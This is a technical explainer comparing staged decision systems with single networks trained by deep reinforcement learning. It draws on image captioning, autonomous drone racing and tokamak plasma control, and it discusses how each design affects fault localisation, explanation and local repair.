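# Replacing a Whole Decision System with One Model Trained by Deep Reinforcement Learning

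## What is replaced, and what it means to inspect and repair a decision system

A staged system is a decision system built from separate parts, each of which passes a defined output to the next. In a self-driving car, for example, a mapping module often turns sensor readings into a map of the surroundings, and a planning module turns the map into a path. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, can replace some or all of the stages with one network. Engineers make this change because the single network sometimes makes better decisions. In exchange, they lose the outputs that passed between the replaced stages, such as a map or a forecast, which a person could check for mistakes.

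### Stages and the boundaries between them

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that writes captions for photographs in three stages. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the photo, choosing from a vocabulary of 1,000 and giving each word a score. A language model, which never receives the photo, combines the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photo and picks the caption. The word list and the sentences are intermediate outputs, meaning results that one stage passes to the next in a form people can read and check.

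Boundaries of this kind let engineers check each stage's output and test or replace a stage on its own. The researchers first scored the detector by itself against lists that people had corrected, and found its precision much lower for objects (0.44) than for activities (0.8). Then they simulated a better version of each stage by paying online workers to correct its output by hand while the rest of the system ran as before. On 1,000 photographs, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's word lists raised the share to 68.0%, removing bad sentences raised it to 59.3%, and choosing the final caption by hand, which is the reranker's job, raised it to 73.6%. All the corrections together raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected the detector to be the best stage to invest in, but correcting the reranker helped more. The whole exercise cost $1,850, and the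 method works only where people can read what passes between the stages.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly receives an observation (a camera image, a stock level), takes an action (steer left, order forty units) and gets back a reward, a number the designers defined to measure how well things are going. A policy is the function that turns the observation into an action, and it can be very short. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Three lines of arithmetic on the car's position and speed give a score to each of three actions, and the car takes the action with the highest score. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network,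 whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them.

Training aims at reward over time. Writing r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, the usual objective, in the form that Tang and Berseth (2024) give in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

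The sum in brackets is the discounted return. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. E stands for the average over all possible chance outcomes. A value function estimates this average from a given starting point. For example, q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the system takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Some methods take the action with the highest estimated value. Others train one network for the policy and another for the values that guide it.

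In a simulator, a policy can learn by trial and error, crashing thousands of times without doing real damage, and engineers can save a situation and return to it. However, the policy also learns the simulator's errors. Training on logged data, a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, also avoids experimenting on the real system, but the data contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took.

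Imitation learning instead trains a policy to copy recorded decisions, without using a reward. Its usual weakness appears when the policy acts by itself. Small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it errs again, as Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AeroRSI*, a study of simulated drones that follow written instructions. Having the expert label the situations that the policy reaches helps, and this clearly beat plain copying in tests by Kohler and colleagues. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own mistakes from the start and is not trained to match a demonstrator, but its training signal is less informative. A reward at the end of a flight shows that the flight failed, but not which action caused the failure.

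### Why engineers want fewer stages

A common criticism of multi-stage systems is that errors accumulate from one stage to the next. If three stages were each right 90% of the time, independently, and none could correct another's mistakes, the whole chain would be right about 73% of the time. In the captioning system, most workers found no good caption among the ten finalists for 19.2% of the photographs, so even a perfect reranker could not have chosen one. One photo showed a guitar, but the detector's vocabulary lacked the word, and no later stage could add it. Errors can also shrink between stages if a later stage has learned to compensate for the typical errors of an earlier one. A single policy may avoid accumulating errors from stage to stage, but it still accumulates them over time, as the drone example shows.

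The other complaint is that engineers usually tune each stage to its own target, and a better score on that target can make the whole system worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a system that a self-driving car might use. One stage estimates distances from a pair of cameras using disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images. Later stages find cars and pedestrians. When the researchers retrained the distance stage to minimise disparity errors, its test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. But the car detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even though they had also retrained the detector to suit. Near objects have large disparities, so the new distance model gained accuracy close to the camera and lost it far away, where most of the cars were.

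That is a small drop on a single dataset, but the pedestrian results make the mechanism more convincing. With the new distance stage, one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. The detector was also training on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers removed those from its training data, the new distance stage raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. They could trace the fault to one stage's training data and fix it there.

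A network trained only on the final reward has no separate stage targets that could conflict with the system's overall goal. The drone-racing experiment in the next section tests how much this matters. The reward itself can still be the wrong target. Training all the stages together may also be impractical. Wu and colleagues point out that an outside supplier may own one of the stages, or that a stage may serve several later ones with conflicting requirements.

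### Replacement comes in degrees

"End-to-end" means trained as one piece from input to final decision, so the term is only informative when the input and the decision are specified. In one of the more modest changes to an existing system, Modi, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *Metareasoning in Modular Software Systems*, kept every stage and intermediate output of a system that finds faces in images and then marks the eyes, nose and mouth. They used reinforcement learning only to choose the stages' settings for each image, with four options for one stage and three for the other. This improved a combined measure of speed and accuracy by 9% or more over the best fixed settings.

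More ambitious designs still leave much outside the network. Sensing is often separate. For example, the Atari-playing policies that Kohler and colleagues tested receive a list of the objects on the screen, so another component has to turn pixels into objects. The *AeroRSI* drone policy turns camera images and an instruction into a movement, but it also receives a rough direction to its target from outside. In board games, a search procedure may look ahead through the moves that a network proposes. Safety limits in ordinary code may cut off a command that is too large. During training, a separate reward model, itself a network, may score the policy's outputs in place of a person. People can still check what passes between the network and each of these parts.

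### Three questions for every case

Interpretability is how well a person can tell from a system's parts or outputs why it made a decision. The word is too broad for comparing designs because it covers three abilities that engineers can have separately. Fault localisation is finding which part of a system caused a bad decision. Explanation is saying why that part behaved as it did. Local repair is correcting the fault in one part without changing how the rest behaves. For example, an engineer may know that the captioning system's detector, which is itself a neural network, supplied a wrong word, and may replace the detector without knowing why it made the error.

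Dividing a system into stages does not always make a fault easy to localise. The captioning system studied by Nushi and colleagues described one photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", but there was no blender. The detector had listed one with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three contributions. *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result for an agent that carries out typed commands in a world of blocks. Workers who knew nothing of the agent's design answered a few questions after each command, such as whether the agent had understood it. When they blamed the language module they were right 89% of the time, but they caught only an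 estimated 43% of its errors.

When a system has no stages to inspect, engineers can look for the kinds of situations in which its policy fails. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) does this for a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The paper collects phrases that predict a wrong answer when they appear in the model's reasoning, and uses them to find text for further training.

One test of whether a policy can be explained is whether a person could work through its computation by hand. Kohler and colleagues approximate this test by translating policies into plain sequential programs and measuring each program's running time and size. The two measures can disagree. A decision tree, which is a branching list of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous but need only a few questions for any one decision. When a model is too large to follow, engineers often fit a simpler one to its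 behaviour and read that instead, but the simpler model can mislead them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that the news organisation ProPublica made this error with COMPAS, a proprietary formula for predicting reoffending, by assuming that a variable that mattered in an approximation also mattered in the formula itself.

A staged system can sometimes be repaired locally, but correcting one stage can also make the final output worse. Workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the word list for a photo of a teddy bear in glasses, and the caption got worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead. Local repair is harder in a network because the same weights produce the output for every situation. Tang and Berseth give an approximation of this effect. When training pushes the output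 for situation s, the output for another situation s′ moves by about k(s′, s) times that push, where k measures how far the two outputs respond to the same weights. In a lookup table with a separate entry for each situation, k is zero, but in a network it generally is not.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained networks on Atari games and found that a single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of all situations. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. The agents were still in training and acted on estimated values, so a tiny shift between two nearly equal values could flip the choice. Many flips probably do no harm, since late in training on the game Pong each update still changed about 5% of choices while the score stayed the same. The result shows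 that changes spread across situations, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a deliberate repair to a finished policy would do damage.

The usual way to limit side effects is to train on what should stay the same as well as on what should change. Tang and Berseth penalise changes on a separate batch of situations, which reduced the side effects and improved learning across several methods. In the drone study, Wu and colleagues report that a policy trained only on repairs drifts elsewhere, for instance by turning too often, so they mix in examples of its existing behaviour from successful flights. Three rounds of the whole procedure raised the success rate from 46.4% to 67.5%. But flying the same policy twice changes the outcome on about a quarter of the routes, which makes it hard to verify that a repair left other behaviour unchanged. The problem also arises outside large policies.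 Sun and colleagues ran into feedback effects when they retrained their language module only on commands it had got wrong, so they switched to retraining on all commands.

Patching the outputs instead of the weights may fail too. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a case study of a compressed robot policy, correcting the policy's commands did not help at any strength, and neither did putting a hard limit on them. More training on the same data was no better. The researchers then collected new training data by recording 324 successful runs by a teacher policy in the setting where the robot policy had to work.

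### Does accuracy cost interpretability?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states the common but disputed view that models that are easier to understand tend to perform worse. On this view, rule sets, decision trees and linear models are easy to follow but do modestly on complex tasks, while deep networks do well but are opaque. The view is plausible because requiring that people can follow a model rules out some models, and the best one may be among them.

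Rudin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They concede one between accuracy and sparsity (using very few variables or rules), but say that sparsity and interpretability are not the same thing. They argue that most methods reach similar accuracy on tables of meaningful variables, and that a model people can read is easier to debug and so ends up more accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports them by citing Hoadley, a designer of credit-scoring models, who found that added complexity brought no gain on his test data. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks work better for images and sound, but argue that networks with readable internal steps can match opaque ones.

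The evidence elsewhere is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models performed better by a limited margin, and a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts that the gap will widen with high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. Many policies in this field receive such input, so results from credit tables are only weak evidence about them.

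The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to copy neural ones. When the copy is a readable model such as a decision tree, this technique is called distillation into rules, and the video-streaming case uses it. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. In some cases a more interpretable policy earned more reward, and no one type of small policy was best on every task. But these results compare policies given the same task and inputs. When a single network replaces a staged system, the training target usually changes too, so a gain in performance may come from the better target rather than from the loss of readable parts.

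## Drone racing: one policy instead of a planner and a controller

In autonomous drone racing, a drone with four propellers flies through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Engineers usually divide the problem between a planner, which works out a path through the gates, and a controller, which turns the path into commands. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) replaced both stages with one neural network and raced it against two staged systems. They then varied the training target and the optimisation method separately to find out which explained the difference in performance.

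### Two staged systems and one policy

Ideally, a racing system would minimise total flight time within the limits of the drone's physics. That takes hours to compute, so no drone can do it in flight. Each of the three systems therefore optimises a substitute objective.

Both staged systems use model predictive control. Many times a second, a program uses a mathematical model of the drone to predict what different commands would do over a short horizon, typically under a second. It picks the sequence of commands that best meets its objective while keeping the drone within its limits. The drone carries out only the first command, and the program repeats the calculation from wherever the drone has ended up. Repeating the calculation corrects small errors, but the predictions will still be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

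In trajectory tracking, a planner computes the fastest possible trajectory before the flight. The trajectory is a timetable that fixes the drone's position, speed and orientation at every instant. The controller then minimises the deviation from it over the next N steps:

cost = Σ ( q‖xₖ − x̄ₖ‖² + r‖uₖ − ūₖ‖² )

Here xₖ is the drone's predicted state at step k, uₖ is the command, and the bars mark the planned values. The weights q and r set how much each kind of deviation counts. The formula doesn't include gates or lap time. If the drone falls behind, the planned values still advance on schedule, and the controller may cut a corner or attempt an impossible manoeuvre to catch up.

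Contouring control uses a path without a timetable. A planner generates the path quickly by treating the drone as a single point, and the controller minimises

cost = Σ ( q‖eₖ‖² + r‖ωₖ‖² ) − ρθ

where eₖ is the drone's distance from the path, ωₖ its rate of rotation and θ the distance it covers along the path. The drone can therefore speed up or slow down as conditions require. An expert has to choose ρ, which sets how much speed matters relative to staying on the path.

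The policy uses no path at all. Its reward at each step is

r(k) = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

where g is the centre of the next gate and pₖ is the drone's position. A drone that moves from 5.0 to 4.7 metres from the gate earns 0.3, less a small penalty for rotating. A collision costs 10 and finishing the race earns 10. The total progress towards a gate is the same by any route, so the reward does not prescribe one. Speed pays because later rewards are discounted. Song and colleagues did not use lap time itself as the reward because it arrives too rarely to show which actions helped.

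The network is small, with two layers of 256 units, and trains in simulation in about ten minutes. It receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates, and it outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. The system is therefore end-to-end only from an estimated state (the drone's position, orientation and velocity) to those four numbers. In the real arena, 36 motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position and orientation 400 times a second, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, turned the readings into the state estimate. A separate controller converted the rotation rates into motor commands.

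### Lap times and crashes

All three systems used the same simple "nominal" model of the drone, for planning and control or for training. Song and colleagues tested them on that model with random changes to thrust and drag, in a more realistic simulator that calculates the air forces on the propeller blades, and on a real drone. In simulation, each system started from 50 random positions.

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Policy |
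|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
| Realistic model | no lap time, 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
| Real drone | no lap time, 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

The tracker had the fastest lap on the nominal model because its plan uses all the available thrust. This leaves none to correct deviations, and on the real drone the tracker crashed immediately after launch. The policy was about 0.2 seconds slower on the nominal model but finished every run. On the real drone, it beat contouring control by only 0.19 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.21, so its clearer advantage is reliability. The averages presumably exclude failed runs, which makes a controller that often crashes look better.

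The staged systems can fly reliably if they fly more slowly. Earlier researchers limited the tracker's thrust and achieved 100% success on a real drone, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Others tuned contouring control by hand at the track and averaged 5.8 seconds. The policy's laps took about 13% less time than the first version's and 8% less than the second's, without any tuning on the real drone.

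Song and colleagues also flew a policy on a more powerful drone, which completed all 15 laps and reached 108 km/h. In one trial, an old battery lost enough voltage to slow the laps, but the drone stayed under control. On a second track, the policy outraced three champion pilots who had practised there for a week. The policy had motion capture and a shorter reaction delay, so the race did not test control alone.

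### A better objective, not a better optimiser

Reinforcement learning had no advantage over model predictive control when both had the same objective. To test whether the policy succeeded because reinforcement learning finds better solutions, Song and colleagues trained another policy to track the same time-optimal trajectory, using the same cost as the staged tracker. This policy followed the trajectory less closely than model predictive control did, on both the nominal and the realistic model. It matched the 4.9-second lap on the nominal model, but both controllers failed on the realistic one.

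They then kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed the objective. They trained one policy to track a trajectory and another to make progress through the gates. Both did well on the nominal model. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate with low lap times. It also flew closer to the gate centres, which left more room for error.

Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it optimised a better objective, not because it was better at optimising. The planned trajectory was an intermediate output that people could read, but the controller had to follow it even when the drone behaved differently from the model and could not fly it.

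The experiments support this conclusion with some limits. They did not test model predictive control with the gate-progress objective, because classical methods cannot optimise it. Those methods generally need cost functions that are smooth and preferably convex, meaning that they have a single valley. The learning method therefore still matters, because it makes the better objective usable. Both experiments were also in simulation. The plan was extreme, with full thrust and a fixed timetable, so its failure does not show that every planned path would do harm.

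### Domain randomisation and the gap between simulation and reality

A simple simulator leaves out the aerodynamic forces, varying delays and falling battery voltages that affect real drones. Engineers commonly prepare for this gap with domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy has to work across a range of slightly different drones. Song and colleagues varied the drag and the relation between commanded and actual thrust.

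Domain randomisation does not explain the difference between the two objectives, because Song and colleagues trained both policies without it. Its contribution on the real drone is harder to judge, because they combined it with careful measurements of the drone and a simulated delay, and they report no real flights of a policy trained without it. The staged systems received no equivalent preparation for model errors, so randomisation may account for some of the policy's lead in the table.

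Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, used much stronger randomisation for a drone that won an international competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Their policy sends commands straight to the motors, with no separate controller for rotation rates. For most of their networks, they varied about 30 physical parameters by 40% or 50%. The fastest network was trained with narrower ranges for some parameters and flew two laps in about 16 seconds. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 88.4% of its 43 real flights. Development or hardware problems caused most of the mishaps.

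When Bahnam and colleagues flew each network 100 times in simulation, the average times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates were poorer predictors. All the networks succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated flights. Randomisation prepares a policy only for the kinds of error that its designers include, and the simulator did not accurately model the errors in camera-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

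### Checking a drone that has no planned path

With a staged system, an engineer can plot the planned path before the flight and check how closely it passes each gate. After a crash, the engineer can compare the planned path with the flown one to help determine whether the planner or the controller was at fault. The policy outputs only the next thrust and rotation rates, so there is no planned path to check or compare.

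Engineers can instead run the policy in a simulator and plot where it flies, as Song and colleagues did from their 50 starting positions. This check is useful, but Bahnam and colleagues found that a simulator can predict lap times well and still predict crashes poorly.

Song and colleagues also examined the value function, which a second network, the critic, learns during training. They placed a simulated drone in front of the third gate, moved it across a horizontal grid while keeping everything else fixed, and plotted the critic's estimate at each position. With the tracking objective, values were high near the planned position and fell with distance, whereas with the gate-progress objective they were high along good routes through the gate and low near its edges.

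The plot helps explain why the gate-progress policy keeps away from the edges, since training gave low values to those positions. But it covers only one gate, at one speed and orientation. The critic also trained in the simulator, so it can share the simulator's errors, and it does not choose the commands in flight. An engineer could not use the plot to confirm that the next flight will clear the gate.

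Song and colleagues explain why the tracker and contouring control failed in the real world, but not why the policy failed in 15% of its real runs. They say the tracker departed from its trajectory at full thrust because of effects missing from its model. They blame contouring control's failures on the difficulty of tuning, since poor settings make the drone either hit gates or fly too slowly. The cause of the policy's failures may still have been traceable, because engineers could have checked the motion-capture data, the battery and the commands, although they could not have compared the flight with a plan.

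### The reply from optimal control

A year later, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) showed in *MPCC++* that a staged system could match the policy's speed. Two of them had also worked on the study by Song and colleagues. Their system is a form of contouring control in which the drone flies inside a virtual tunnel. The tunnel follows a centreline through the gates, narrowing at each gate and widening in between. The controller puts little weight on following the centreline, so the drone can take shortcuts, even through the corners of gates. Krinner and colleagues also corrected the drone model with data from real flights on the same track and tuned the controller's eight parameters automatically in simulation.

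On the same type of real drone and the same track, this system averaged 5.38 seconds with 100% success. The policy's figures, 5.35 seconds and 85%, are identical to those of Song and colleagues, so they probably do not come from new flights. The test had only ten runs of three laps each. A controller that succeeds in 85% of runs would complete ten in a row about one time in five, so the difference in reliability is uncertain. The improvement over the older contouring control is more convincing. With the same automatic tuning but no tunnel, the older method took 5.67 seconds and had a 59.3% success rate. With the tunnel but without the corrected drone model, the new system took 5.41 seconds and had no failures.

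These results suggest that the problem in the earlier study was the rigid plan, rather than having a planning stage at all. The tunnel is an intermediate output that an engineer can plot and check, but it still lets the controller choose its own route.

Engineers can also narrow the tunnel for safety or widen it for speed, as Krinner and colleagues did between test runs without retuning the controller. Changing the safety margin of a trained policy would normally require changing its reward and retraining it. Retraining may take only ten minutes, but the new policy could behave differently elsewhere on the track.

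Krinner and colleagues prove that the drone stays inside the tunnel under ideal conditions, but the version they flew does not have this guarantee. With a hard boundary, small model errors can leave the controller with no permitted command, so they replaced the boundary with a steep penalty for crossing it. They also say their system requires more training time and considerably more engineering effort than reinforcement learning. It must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which they did on a desktop computer rather than on the drone, and it assumes accurate knowledge of the gate positions.

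*Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) improved the staged approach further by reusing earlier laps. Its controller stores the states the drone passed through on successful laps. Since the drone has already finished the course from each of these states, the controller can plan a faster route that leads back to one of them. On a real drone, this cut 6.05% from the lap time of the most aggressively tuned version of MPCC++. Zhao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs too much training data, often needs retraining for a new track and makes safety hard to guarantee. Their own method needs another controller to supply the first successful lap.

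Which approach works better also depends on the task. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compares learned and classical controllers on a drone with a fixed arm, whose tip has to follow a moving target. It finds that unequal test conditions can produce misleading results. After both types were carefully tuned, the classical controller had smaller errors once it had settled and did better on slower tasks, while the learned one did better on agile ones. Racing requires great agility, so the policy's success there is weak evidence about slower flight.

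### Racing from camera images

Motion capture works only in an arena full of cameras, so researchers have been moving state estimation onto the drone. Some keep it as a separate stage. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone with separate modules for vision, state estimation and control. The drone beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive against a champion in an arena without it.

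The Abu Dhabi winner, built by Bahnam and colleagues, also estimates its state separately from the policy, using a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors. One network marks the pixels that belong to gates, and other software combines these with a map of the track and a model of the drone to produce the estimate that the policy receives. The drone eliminated three champion pilots in the knockout rounds. The organisers' results list no finishing times for the pilots in the heats they lost, or for either side in the final. But the drone's two recorded times, 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, were well below the best human time from the semi-finals onwards, 19.71 seconds.

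Because state estimation was separate from the policy, Bahnam and colleagues could correct for a change in camera angle without retraining the policy. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle often changed after a crash. They would then fly the track with one of their safer networks and record the camera images. A program then searched for the camera angle at which the gate outlines predicted from the drone's estimated position best overlapped the outlines in the images.

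Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) also removed this boundary. In *Dream to Fly*, they trained a policy that turns pixels into flight commands, and it learned to point the camera towards the gates without a reward for doing so. In the real flights, however, a computer rendered the images from motion-capture measurements instead of taking them from a camera, as Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) point out in *SkyDreamer*.

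SkyDreamer flew with a real camera and did all its computing on board. A separate network still marks the gates in each image. The policy then turns the resulting black-and-white picture, along with motion readings and a list of upcoming gates, into motor commands. Verraest and colleagues counted 75 laps on small tracks, and SkyDreamer completed all of them. On a larger track, it succeeded in five of six flights, at up to 21 metres per second. Training took about 50 hours.

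To make the system easier to inspect, Verraest and colleagues added a decoder, a network that translates its internal numbers into physical quantities such as position, speed and camera angle. They trained the decoder in simulation, where the true values are available. In simulated tests, its position estimates were typically within 10 to 15 centimetres. In one real flight, a failing battery cut the maximum motor speed by about 30%. The decoded estimate followed the drop, and the drone changed its path and finished all five laps.

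The decoded values also help engineers locate faults. They can replay the recorded inputs from a flight through a retrained network and check whether its estimates have improved, without flying again. In one flight, which is not included in the 75 laps, the software never registered that the drone had passed a gate because the position estimate was slightly wrong. Verraest and colleagues fixed this by moving the threshold in that software by 15 centimetres. The crash on the larger track probably happened because the camera angle was outside the range used in training. That explanation came from a calibration before the flight, not from the network.

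The decoder does not fully replace a separate state-estimation stage. The part of the network that chooses motor commands uses the internal numbers directly, and the decoded values affect the flight only by updating the list of upcoming gates, so correcting a decoded speed would not change the next command. Some training runs also produced poor estimates of the drone's physical parameters with no significant loss of flight performance. The decoder estimates the drone's current state, not its future route, so there is still no planned path to check before flight.

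## Fusion plasma: one network instead of a chain of controllers

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into electrons and nuclei. Physicists build tokamaks to develop nuclear fusion as a source of electricity. Coils around the vessel must keep the plasma off the walls, maintain the electric current flowing through it and hold its cross-section in a chosen shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual chain of estimators and feedback loops with one neural network. This saved engineering effort, but they did not run a conventional controller on the same tasks, so it is unclear which approach is more accurate.

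### The conventional chain

The shape of a plasma affects how well it holds heat and where its exhaust lands on the wall. Stretching the cross-section vertically helps the plasma hold heat but makes it unstable, so a small movement up or down grows within milliseconds. If the controllers fail to correct this movement, the plasma can collapse in a disruption, which may damage the machine.

No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so software infers it from the readings of wire loops and small probes that measure the magnetic field around the plasma. This calculation, called equilibrium reconstruction, searches for a distribution of current inside the plasma that fits the readings and satisfies the Grad-Shafranov equation, under which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure. It produces a map of the magnetic field, and the plasma's edge is the outermost closed surface on that map.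 The edge either touches the wall or passes through an X-point, where the field within the cross-section is zero. Physicists call a plasma with an X-point on its edge "diverted".

Before an experiment, engineers calculate the coil currents that should produce the planned plasma shape. During the experiment, separate feedback loops correct the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current. An outer loop compares the reconstructed shape with the target and adjusts the coil currents. Many of these loops use PID control, which computes a command from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers have to keep the loops from interfering with one another, and a new plasma shape requires substantial redesign. But they can inspect the reconstructed shape, its distance from the target and each loop's correction.

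### From sensor readings to coil voltages

Degrave and colleagues tested their network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with 19 control coils. The network receives 92 magnetic readings from loops, probes and coil-current sensors, and target values for the plasma's current and shape. It maps these inputs directly to a voltage command for every coil 10,000 times a second, without using a reconstruction of the plasma's shape. The network has only 50 microseconds for each calculation, which limits its size. The critic can be much larger because it runs only during training.

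The researchers trained the policy in a simulator that combines the Grad-Shafranov equation with circuit equations for the coils, the vessel and the plasma. The simulator does not calculate how heat and current spread inside the plasma, so they randomly varied the plasma's pressure, current profile and electrical resistance during training (domain randomisation). They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. They used the trained policy on TCV without further tuning. A conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time.

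In a test of basic manoeuvres, the policy raised the current in the plasma, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and created an X-point. The root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in current and 0.75 cm in shape, well within the goals of 5 kA and 2 cm. The researchers measured the shape afterwards by reconstruction, which is accurate to only about 1 cm.

Other policies produced a shape proposed for the international ITER experiment, a reversed D shape, and a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide. Another produced a "snowflake", which has two X-points and spreads the exhaust over several places on the wall. That policy brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm. Shape errors in these four experiments ranged from 0.65 to 1.6 cm. The researchers also held two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

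The droplets best show how reinforcement learning simplified controller design. Degrave and colleagues say that existing methods could probably stabilise them, but only after a great deal of work on precomputed coil currents, real-time estimators and tuning. They instead changed the simulated starting state and wrote a reward for keeping each droplet in place while its current rose. But they still needed an accurate simulator, a workable reward and a new round of training for each experiment.

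The reward has to combine many goals. Each goal gets a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest scores get extra weight in the combined reward. Exceeding an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, ends the simulated run with a large penalty.

Researchers can also design the reward to work around hardware faults. TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The researchers used the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy learned to use higher voltages during reversals. The policy is free to choose anything the reward doesn't specify. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability.

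### Repairing the shape error

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to close an accuracy gap between these policies and classical controllers. They began with the reward for shape. It converts an error d into a score

x = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19ᶻ)), where z = (d − good) / (bad − good)

An error at or below the "good" threshold scores 1, and an error equal to the "bad" threshold scores 0.1. The original thresholds were 0.5 cm for "good" and 5 cm for "bad" (assuming the published values are in metres), so reducing an error below 0.5 cm did not raise the score. The researchers tightened the thresholds to 0 and 2.5 cm, which lowered the score for a 0.5 cm error from 1 to 0.71.

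The scores for the different goals then combine into one reward:

R = Σ wᵢxᵢ exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αxᵢ)

The weights wᵢ set the importance of each goal, and a negative α gives the lowest score more influence. With equal weights and α = −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.33, whereas their average is 0.6. A policy therefore gains little reward from controlling the current perfectly while the shape is poor.

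For a plasma that only had to hold its shape, the stricter scoring cut the average simulated error by 65%, from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. On the snowflake task, policies trained from the start with strict X-point scoring usually failed to bring the second X-point into place. Their early attempts scored so low that the reward gave little indication of how to improve. Training with the lenient reward first and then the strict one worked better, reducing the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. Extra training with the lenient reward alone reduced it only to 0.54 cm.

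The stricter reward halved the error in simulation, but the improvement did not carry over fully to the real tokamak, TCV. When the task was to hold a shape, the error on TCV was 1.21 cm with an older policy, 0.70 cm with a new policy trained with the original reward and 0.86 cm with one trained with the stricter reward. Each figure comes from a single discharge. The researchers suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the policy trained with the stricter reward handled this less well.

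The repaired snowflake policy reduced the X-point error on TCV from 3.66 to 1.74 cm while it had control, but the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The plasma's vertical oscillations had grown, and its edge had switched back and forth between the two X-points. Tracey and colleagues could use the reconstructed shapes to describe how control was lost, but they did not identify what in the policy caused it.

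### Removing a steady error in the plasma current

The original policies also left a steady-state error, an offset that remains after a system has settled. Classical controllers remove it with an integral term. Suppose that keeping the plasma current on target takes a constant extra 10 volts. A controller whose command is proportional to the error produces those 10 volts only while there is an error. If it adds 5 volts for each kiloampere of error, the current settles 2 kA away from the target. An integral term adds the accumulated error:

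u(t) = Kₚe(t) + Kᵢ ∫ e(t) dt

Here u is the command, e is the error, and Kₚ and Kᵢ are gains that the engineer sets. While any error remains, the integral keeps changing, and so does the command. If the loop is stable, it can settle only when the error is zero, and the integral term then supplies all 10 volts.

The policy had no equivalent because it computed each command from only the present readings and targets, with no memory of earlier errors. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could learn to accumulate the error, but Tracey and colleagues thought it was more likely to overfit to the simulator. They instead gave the policy an additional input, the average error in plasma current since the start of control. This fix required retraining the policy but no new reward.

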